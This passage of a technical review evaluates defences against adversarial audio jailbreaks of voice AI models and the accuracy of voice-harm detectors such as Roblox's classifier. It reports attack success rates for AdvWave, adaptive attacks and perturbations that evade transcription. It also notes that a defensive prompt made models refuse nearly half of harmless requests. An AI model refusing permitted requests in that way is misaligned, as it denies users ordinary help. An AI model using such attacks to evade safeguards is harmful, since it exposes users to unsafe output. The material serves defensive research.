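### Cleaning the audio first

Another defence is input purification, which means changing the audio slightly before a model processes it. Small changes can break up a perturbation, because it often depends on exact values in the sound, but they usually leave speech understandable. Jin and colleagues compared several kinds of purification on synthetic requests, and the table shows how often AdvWave attacks succeeded.

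| Defence | Qwen2-Audio (%) | LLaMA-Omni (%) | Lyra-Base (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4 | 78.1 | 23.1 |
| Random noise | 3.7 | 54.8 | 0.2 |
| Smoothing | 7.1 | 56.5 | 8.9 |
| Lower sampling rate | 10.6 | 54.2 | 12.1 |
| Safety reminder in the prompt | 27.5 | 46.2 | 6.9 |
| ALMGuard | 3.1 | 2.9 | 10.6 |

ALMGuard defends a model by adding the same small change to every clip. The change is computed to make the model more likely to refuse harmful requests, and it is confined to frequencies that matter little for recognising speech. ALMGuard was the only defence that worked well on LLaMA-Omni, where more than half of the attacks still succeeded when random noise was added. Noise also didn't help against attacks that used persuasive wording, which succeeded on Qwen2-Audio 47.6% of the time without noise and 50.3% with it.

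Purification affects every user, including those who aren't attackers. Djanibekov and colleagues measured this effect for Qwen2-Audio on real audiobook recordings and on a chat test scored out of ten.

| Defence | Word error rate, clear speech (%) | Word error rate, harder speech (%) | Chat score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.64 | 5.25 | 6.77 |
| Noise-removal software | 3.40 | 6.80 | 6.28 |
| Light random noise | 7.25 | 21.30 | 5.96 |
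| Strong random noise | 27.88 | 58.10 | 5.25 |
| Patching 5% of internal values | 3.15 | 5.89 | 6.80 |

Even light noise quadrupled the error rate on the harder recordings. Noise-removal software affected the error rate much less and raised the share of attacks that failed from 20.5% to 99.2%. The 99.2% may be too high, because the researchers counted an attack as failed if the answer lacked certain affirmative or harmful phrases, which would include meaningless answers. They measured error rates on human speech but tested the attacks only on synthetic speech.

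The last row shows activation patching, a method that Djanibekov and colleagues propose. It replaces the internal values most sensitive to noise with values from a cleaner copy of the clip. In the safety tests, that copy was the original recording from before the attack, which a real defender wouldn't have. The tests of the method's drawbacks used noise-removal software instead. It is therefore unclear how safe the practical version is. It also takes about three times as much computation as running the model normally.

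These attacks targeted the model without its defence, but an attacker who knows about the purification can take it into account. Jin and colleagues report that ALMGuard withstands such adaptive attacks, but their comparison above doesn't test the simpler defences against them. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) tests simpler defences against adaptive attacks on systems that check whether a voice belongs to a particular person. It uses the same type of encoder as AudioGuard's voice classifier. The study reports equal error rates, which are measured with the system set to make misses and false alarms equally often and would be 50% for guessing.

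| Defence | Equal error rate under attack (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 69.35 |
| Random noise | 41.60 |
| AudioPure | 10.40 |

The attacks in each row took the defence into account. Random noise left the system only a little better than guessing. AudioPure, which uses a diffusion model to reconstruct cleaner speech, worked much better. Attacks computed against the noise-protected system produced an error rate of only 2.4% once the researchers removed the noise. An attack designed for one system can therefore fail against a slightly different one, which is another reason to interpret AudioGuard's score on AdvWave cautiously.

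The same study also uses purification to detect attacks. If cleaning a clip changes the system's score sharply, the clip is probably adversarial. This check worked well with most of the purifiers tested, but the attacks weren't designed to evade it. A harm detector could use the same check, with a threshold set on recordings of real people.

Purifying audio can help one part of a detector but hurt another. According to *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), purifying audio for speech recognition can remove the evidence that a deepfake detector needs. AudioGuard could send purified audio to Whisper and the original to its voice classifier, but this would leave the classifier unprotected.

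### Training on perturbed speech

Adversarial training prepares a model for the worst case directly. At each step, the developer computes a damaging perturbation for the model's current weights, θ, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered clip:

Choose θ to minimise E[max L(f(x + δ), y)], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε inside the maximum

Alexos and colleagues used this method on models that answer spoken requests. Their training data had about four hours of synthetic harmful requests and up to 150 hours of synthetic harmless ones. They then used full access to each defended model's weights to compute attacks specifically for that model. The table shows the share of safe answers from the larger of their two models.

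| Training | No attack (%) | Strongest attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 59.1 | 12.1 |
| Ordinary safety training | 97.0 | 48.5 |
| Adversarial training | 100.0 | 71.2 |

This is a clear improvement, but the test had only 66 requests, so the margin of error on the 71.2% is about 11 percentage points. The language model that judged the answers also flagged only 65% of the responses that people considered unsafe. If it missed unsafe answers at the same rate here and flagged no safe ones, the true share of safe answers would be about 56%.

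The result also depended heavily on the training data. With only 25 hours of harmless speech, the larger model gave safe answers 18.2% of the time under the strongest attack. The smaller model reached 33.3% at best, and adding more harmless speech eventually made it less safe. Developers therefore can't assume that training data that works for one model will work for another.

Alexos and colleagues found that adversarial training slightly increased the share of answers relevant to the question, from 83% with ordinary safety training to 86%. But they measured relevance on harmful requests under attack and don't report how often the model refused harmless ones, so the effect on ordinary users is unknown. A harm detector trained this way would need a separate test of its false positive rate, preferably on human speech.

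### Safer models refuse more harmless requests

Feng, Li Liang and colleagues measured both sides of this trade-off for VoiceSHIELD and for a written instruction for the protected model to be careful. The averages in the third column cover unaltered harmful requests and five kinds of attack.

| Defence | Success with 20 sound alterations (%) | Average success (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
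|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.3 | 24.5 | 17.1 |
| VoiceSHIELD | 18.9 | 16.5 | 30.7 |
| Defensive instruction | 2.2 | 6.4 | 46.1 |

VoiceSHIELD stopped few of the altered clips, even though its training had included recordings of human actors. The instruction stopped about 90% of them, but it also made the models refuse nearly half of the harmless requests, so some of its apparent robustness may come from making the models more reluctant to answer anything. VoiceSHIELD adds only 0.136 seconds per request, and blocking a request saves time because the larger model doesn't have to write an answer.

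A more selective defence might examine the values computed inside the protected model. In *AEGIS*, Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026) found that harmful requests were still distinguishable from harmless ones in the middle layers of six models, even when the models went on to give unsafe answers. (This project is unrelated to the voice-agent tests and text dataset with similar names.) Their defence uses a small classifier in a middle layer to decide when to strengthen refusal in later layers. Unlike a cascade, it uses the protected model's own interpretation of the sound, which avoids mismatches with a separate transcript.

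Across three collections of attacks, AEGIS lowered the average rate of unsafe answers from 17.9% to 0.4%, or to 2.6% when its training data excluded the collection used for testing. The average refusal rate for harmless requests rose from 16.9% to 23.2%, an increase Liao and colleagues call marginal. For one model, Gemma 4, the rate almost doubled, from 10.8% to 21.2%. These requests were synthetic and deliberately resembled harmful ones, so ordinary users might see fewer refusals. The researchers did not test attacks designed to defeat AEGIS itself.

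They also compared it with other defences on Qwen2-Audio. First transcribing the audio with Whisper lowered unsafe answers from 42.5% to 3.2% on conversations with hidden harmful content, but raised them from 16.7% to 31.1% on another collection. Perhaps Qwen2-Audio processed some of those requests more accurately as clean text than as speech, and so gave more useful harmful answers. ALMGuard, which had worked well against AdvWave on the same model, did not reduce unsafe answers on any of the three collections. A developer who tests defences against only one kind of attack could easily choose one that fails against others.

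### Human speech may be easier to attack

A harm detector could be more vulnerable to perturbations in human speech than in synthetic speech, even if it labels both correctly when they are unaltered. In the two-measurement example, the threat is 0.2 from the point where the detector would miss it (its score of 1 divided by the length of the weight vector, 5). If a human voice lowers the score to 0.5, the detector still catches the threat, but the distance falls to 0.1, so a perturbation half the size is enough to hide it. Measuring accuracy on unaltered recordings wouldn't reveal this added vulnerability.

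Alexos and colleagues tested only synthetic requests because they knew of no public collection of people reading such requests aloud. RedVox's participants have since made such recordings. Researchers could compare human and synthetic readings of the same sentences by measuring how much each can be altered before the detector fails.

Playing the altered clips through a loudspeaker in an ordinary room would then show how well the attacks work outside a computer. Echo and a cheap microphone could disrupt a perturbation much as lowering the sampling rate does. Lowering the rate stopped most AdvWave attacks on Qwen2-Audio but fewer than a third of those on LLaMA-Omni. But Feng, Li Liang and colleagues describe attacks designed to survive physical playback, so a developer can't assume that playing a clip in a room will remove the perturbation.

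## Detectors on live voice traffic

Roblox's voice safety classifier is probably the best-documented detector that screens real conversations. Roblox trained it entirely on hundreds of thousands of hours of players' voice chat, but at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of harmless English clips, the latest version catches only 68% of harmful ones. Near-perfect scores on synthetic clips are therefore somewhat suspect. No developer appears to have published field results for a detector trained only on synthetic speech. Live systems still provide indirect evidence, because most of what people say is harmless, and a detector that flags human voices slightly too often will overwhelm moderators with false alarms.

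### Real voices with automatic labels

In the card for the first version of the classifier, Roblox uses "synthetic data pipeline" to refer to the automatic labels from its speech recogniser and text filter, not synthetic voices. None of the company's descriptions of its training data mentions synthetic speech.

Clips from live voice traffic contain real voices, unlike TTS clips, but labels based on transcripts are only as accurate as the transcripts. If the speech recogniser mistranscribes a threat as small talk, the classifier trains on a threat labelled harmless. Roblox's *Launching More Languages for Our Open-Source Voice Safety Model* (2025) acknowledges that transcript-based labels miss nuances of voice chat and describes a second stage of training on clips labelled by people.

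Roblox could have used the labelling software as a cascaded detector, but judged that transcribing all voice chat would be too slow and expensive. Its engineers instead trained end-to-end classifiers to reproduce the software's labels. One of the first, a fine-tuned copy of the speech encoder WavLM, took 102 milliseconds to process each second of audio. A smaller model that learned from a Whisper-based one took 50 milliseconds.

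| Version | Machine-labelled training speech (hours) | Human-labelled training speech (hours) | English recall at a 1% false positive rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2024) | 2,374 | none | 30.9 |
| 2 (2025) | over 100,000 | amount not given | 59.1 |
| 3 (2026) | 250,000 | 29,000 | 67.9 |

More data may not explain all of the improvement, because Roblox also changed the model's design and added human labels.

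Version 1 also did far better on an easier measure, average precision, which averages precision over all thresholds. Roblox reports a score of 94.48% on 9,795 clips labelled by people, but 57% of those clips broke the rules, so guessing would have scored about 57%. The same model caught only 30.9% of violations in English voice chat at a 1% false positive rate. Both tests used human speech, so synthetic voices can't explain the gap. On a set with so many violations, a model can have a high average precision at thresholds that would flag far too many harmless clips in live use. Roblox warned in 2024 that strong results on clips resembling abuse reports might not carry over to all voice chat.

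### Slurs are easier to detect than bullying

In *Enhancing Multilingual Voice Toxicity Detection with Speech-Text Alignment*, Liu, Nandwana and colleagues at the company (2024) trained classifiers on up to 11,800 hours of real voice chat in five languages. During training, they pushed the classifier's internal representation of each clip towards a text encoder's representation of the transcript, but the trained classifier needs only the audio. The table shows average precision by type of harm for a classifier trained only on English and tested on 493 hours of human-labelled English speech.

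| Type of harm | Share of test hours (%) | Without text in training (%) | With text in training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity | 64 | 93.80 | 95.35 |
| Racism | 11 | 66.26 | 77.25 |
| Bullying | 15 | 37.15 | 40.84 |
| Dating and sexting | 12 | 35.39 | 37.90 |

Guessing would score roughly the share in the second column, so the profanity score is less impressive than it looks and the racism score is more impressive. Liu and colleagues suggest that profanity and racism are easier to detect because they depend more on particular words. Bullying often uses ordinary words against someone. A synthetic test full of slurs and explicit threats could therefore overstate how well a detector would catch bullying, even if the voices were perfectly realistic.

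Adding text during training improved the detection of racism most, which suggests that the audio classifier's main difficulty was capturing the meaning of the words. Text-to-speech clips come with exact transcripts, so a developer could use the same method on them.

### Precision depends on how much harm is in the test

Version 3 of the classifier covers 30 languages. Roblox gives recall and precision for each at a 1% false positive rate, and from these we can work out how much of each test set was harmful:

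Harmful clips / harmless clips = (precision × false positive rate) / ((1 − precision) × recall)

For English, this is (0.685 × 0.01) / (0.315 × 0.679) = 0.032, so about 3% of the clips were harmful.

| Language | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | Harmful share of test clips, calculated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 67.9 | 68.5 | 3 |
| German | 67.4 | 66.5 | 3 |
| Japanese | 49.5 | 58.3 | 3 |
| Czech | 29.5 | 67.1 | 6 |
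| Russian | 37.7 | 88.8 | 17 |
| Polish | 75.2 | 94.9 | 20 |

The classifier misses more than 60% of Russian violations, yet 89% of its Russian flags are correct because harmful clips are so common in the test. If harmful clips were as common in the Polish test as in the English one, the share of Polish flags that are correct would fall from 95% to about 71%.

Test sets also change over time. Roblox's version 3 card lists lower recall than version 2 had in seven of the eight languages they share, although the company reports an overall gain of 14%, weighted by how much players use each language. The calculated share of harmful Portuguese clips fell from 9% to 3% between the two cards, so the test sets must have differed, and the scores don't show whether the classifier got worse in those seven languages.

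### MuTox: human speech doesn't guarantee a good detector

Outside researchers can't train on Roblox's audio, but they can use MuTox. Costa-jussà and colleagues trained a small classifier on MuTox's human speech and on labelled text. The classifier accepts either audio or a Whisper transcript because its encoder, SONAR, represents speech and text in the same way.

AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random toxic clip higher than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.50. For English, the AUC was 0.63 from audio and 0.75 from transcripts. Averaged across languages, it was 0.79 from audio and 0.80 from transcripts.

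The English results look worse at a fixed threshold. With thresholds set so that about 40% of flagged clips were toxic, the classifier caught 23% of toxic clips from audio and 67% from transcripts. Catching 67% at that precision implies that it also flagged about a fifth of the clean clips, which would be far too many for a live service.

So a detector can do poorly on human recordings even after training on human recordings. When a detector trained on synthetic speech does poorly, the causes may be the same, such as a small training set or ambiguous labels. The comparison may also favour transcripts. Text classifiers helped choose the clips, so speech that is toxic only in tone was less likely to be included.

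### When listeners disagree about the label

In *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias*, Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024) rechecked 1,954 English and Spanish clips from MuTox. Three annotators per language listened to the clips, corrected the transcripts and noted any mention of groups such as women or Muslims. In the first round, all three agreed about toxicity on only 66% of clips. In one case, the annotators couldn't tell whether a speaker who said "you fuckers" was joking.

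The label a TTS clip inherits from its text doesn't reflect this uncertainty. The text may be clearly labeled harmful, but a person saying the same words to a friend might mean no harm. Labels on human speech are also imperfect, so some of a detector's measured errors on it will be disagreements about what counts as harmful.

Bell and colleagues then compared four classifiers, including two versions of MuTox. When clips mentioned a group, the transcript-only version raised more false alarms, while the version with access to audio raised fewer. Whisper made mistakes in 21% of the transcripts, but correcting them barely changed the false alarms on group mentions, so the problem seems to be mainly how the classifiers interpret the words.

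The evidence for audio is still tentative. The audio version flagged none of the 48 clips whose toxicity the annotators couldn't settle, but that is a small sample, and the study has no significance tests. It also had the lowest F1 of the four classifiers, so some of its caution came from missing toxic clips.

Even if hearing the speaker reduces these false alarms, training a detector on synthetic clips might not. The delivery in each clip would have to match what the speaker meant, but many developers choose the delivery at random, as Avinash and colleagues did for Protect.

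### How OpenAI tests its voice models

Companies that run voice assistants have access to real conversations but also rely on synthetic prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes converting existing text tests into speech with Voice Engine, its own TTS model. GPT-4o answered safely 99% of the time in text and 100% in audio. It accepted 89% of harmless requests in text and 91% in audio.

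OpenAI cautioned that its synthetic prompts might not represent what users say and might miss the effects of intonation, background noise and cross-talk. It also compared three preset voices with a group it called "human voices" and found no difference in safety behaviour. But Voice Engine generated the second group too, from 27 recorded voice samples. The test therefore shows that the model behaved consistently across synthetic voices, but not whether it would behave the same way with real speech.

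More than 100 external red teamers, who try to make a system misbehave so that its developer can fix it, tested GPT-4o before its release, between March and June 2024. Together they spoke 45 languages, and in the last phase 65 of them held live voice conversations with the model through the iPhone app. Such red teaming can find failures that a script wouldn't provoke, but it doesn't measure how often they occur in ordinary use. The deployed system also included a cascade, which transcribed the audio and ran OpenAI's existing text moderation on the transcript.

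OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports results on recordings from users who had agreed to share them, as well as on synthetic prompts. The table shows the share of safe replies from Advanced Voice Mode and the newer GPT-Live-1.

| Subject | Real prompts, older (%) | Real prompts, newer (%) | Synthetic prompts, older (%) | Synthetic prompts, newer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 96 | 97 | 76 | 97 |
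| Illicit behaviour | 74 | 97 | 63 | 97 |
| Mental health | 90 | 90 | 57 | 84 |
| Personal data | 96 | 96 | 90 | 97 |
| Emotional reliance | 88 | 82 | 72 | 91 |
| Self-harm | 89 | 96 | 72 | 98 |
| Average | 89 | 93 | 72 | 94 |

The new model improved by an average of 22 percentage points on synthetic prompts but only four on real ones, partly because the older model had more room to improve on the synthetic prompts. For emotional reliance, the score rose on synthetic prompts but fell on real ones, although OpenAI says the fall wasn't statistically significant. A developer with only the synthetic results would have expected a clear improvement in emotional reliance.

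The difference probably comes more from wording than from voices. OpenAI wrote the synthetic prompts to test particular rules, whereas real users were often ambiguous, had longer conversations and kept pushing after a refusal. The company warns that strong synthetic results "may not translate to production behavior". It also transcribed the real recordings before generating replies, so those scores may be weak evidence of how the model handles the sound itself.

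These tests evaluate the model's replies, not a harm detector. GPT-Live also has separate checks that can interrupt a reply or end a conversation, but the card gives no recall or false positive rate for them. Red teamers tested the model with such protections switched off, so their findings don't show how well these checks work.

### How a small voice shift can ruin a detector

Suppose one utterance in 1,000 is harmful, and a detector has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. In 100,000 utterances, it catches 90 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flags 999 of the 99,900 safe ones, so about 8% of its flags are correct. If the false positive rate rises to 2%, it wrongly flags 1,998 safe utterances, and the share of correct flags falls to about 4%.

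A slight change in how the detector scores human voices could cause this. If the scores of safe synthetic clips follow a bell curve, the threshold for a 1% false positive rate is 2.33 standard deviations above their average. If human voices raised safe scores by 0.27 standard deviations, the false positive rate would double. Overall accuracy would fall from 99% to 98%, a change that An and colleagues' test on 300 sentences could not have detected.

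Larger shifts would make a detector unusable. ToxiAlert flagged about 36% of safe human clips in one test. At that rate, it would raise more than 400 false alarms for every harmful utterance it caught.

The effect of false positives depends on the service. About 3% of the English clips in Roblox's test were harmful, so most of the classifier's flags were right. If only one clip in 1,000 were harmful, the same recall and false positive rate would mean that only 6% of flags were right. At Roblox's peak of 10,000 requests per second, a 1% false positive rate could produce nearly 100 false flags every second. A false flag is a nuisance if it only triggers a warning, but it could do real harm if it leads to a ban or cuts off a call to a helpline.

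A developer who has only synthetic harmful speech can still measure a detector's false positive rate on human speech, because harmless recordings are plentiful. If the detector raises no false alarms on 3,000 independent safe clips, its false positive rate is probably below 0.1%. VoiceSHIELD-Small's test on actors' speech had only 647 safe clips, too few to show a rate that low. The recordings should come from the service itself if possible, since its microphones and users may differ from those in a public collection. Roblox, for example, adjusted version 2's scores for its own voice chat.

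Raising the threshold can bring the false positive rate back down, but it also lowers recall. In the bell-curve example, raising it enough to offset the shift would reduce recall from 90% to about 84%, assuming that harmful scores have the same spread and haven't shifted. Testing these assumptions requires recordings of real harmful speech.

### Attackers with synthetic voices

Some attackers also use synthetic voices, and synthetic training speech may match their attacks more closely than recordings of people do. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Voices, Real Threats*, point out that a synthetic voice hides the attacker's identity. It can also embarrass the TTS company if listeners recognise the voice as one of its products. Biometric Update's *Synthetic voice attacks challenge trust across platforms and systems* reports a warning that adults could use synthetic voices to pose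 as children in live game chat. The warning includes no figures on how often this happens.

Synthetic training speech may still be a poor match for real attacks. Choudhury and colleagues' audio-only robocall detector did much worse on an unfamiliar TTS system, and attackers can choose among many systems and switch when a new one appears. An adult who disguises their own voice during a conversation may also keep natural pauses and interruptions that a TTS system reading a script would lack.

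Even if every attacker used text-to-speech, most harmless speech would still come from people, so the false positive rate would still depend on how the detector handles human speech. A detector that had learned to flag synthetic voices would catch many of these attackers, but it would also flag people who speak through a communication device because they can't use their own voice.

A cascade avoids some of this trouble, because clear synthetic speech is easy to transcribe. Chen and colleagues tested moderation against several ways of making commercial TTS systems speak harmful text. Checking the text that the TTS model produces alongside its audio detected 57% to 93% of attacks, but only the TTS provider can do this. A platform that receives the finished audio must transcribe it first, and they found that adversarial perturbations easily defeated that defence.

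### Missed attacks leave no record

Roblox reports that US users filed over 50% fewer abuse reports per hour of speech after it launched its first classifier and began notifying players about violations. For the initial rollout, it reports a 15.3% fall in severe abuse reports and an 11.4% fall in violations per minute of speech. The classifier may well have reduced abuse, but these figures don't measure how much it missed, because they leave out abuse that the classifier didn't detect and nobody reported. Players who assume that software is listening may stop filing reports, and some may learn to phrase their abuse so that neither the software nor a moderator notices.

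Counting the attacks a detector misses requires examining speech it didn't flag. Kaushik and Hasan (2026) did something similar for text chat in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*. They collected about 2 million messages from four games and labelled 99,800 by hand, which let them check how well language models could judge the messages. They found numerous unsafe messages that had escaped moderation, including grooming and bullying. The same method could be used on voice chat, although these results don't apply to it.

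The number of unflagged clips that reviewers must hear to find missed harm depends on how rare that harm is. By Roblox's English figures, 1,000 unflagged clips would contain about ten violations. In the example with one harmful utterance in 1,000, reviewers would have to hear nearly 10,000 unflagged clips to find one. They could save time by concentrating on clips that scored just below the threshold, but they would then miss threats that the detector had rated as plainly harmless, so some of the sample has to be random.

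The reviewers will also make mistakes. Roblox describes its classifier as more accurate than human moderators, but PC Gamer's *Humans still surpass machines* reports that two Roblox employees said people are sometimes better at moderation. Having several people label each clip, as Liu and colleagues did for their test sets, reduces the effect of any one person's errors.

A platform with live voice traffic could also compare training data directly. It could have text-to-speech software read its transcripts, train a second copy of its detector on that audio, and run both copies on the same conversations without acting on the second copy's flags. Moderators would label a random sample of the clips on which the two disagreed. Attacks that both copies missed would go uncounted, but they wouldn't affect the difference in how many attacks each copy caught.
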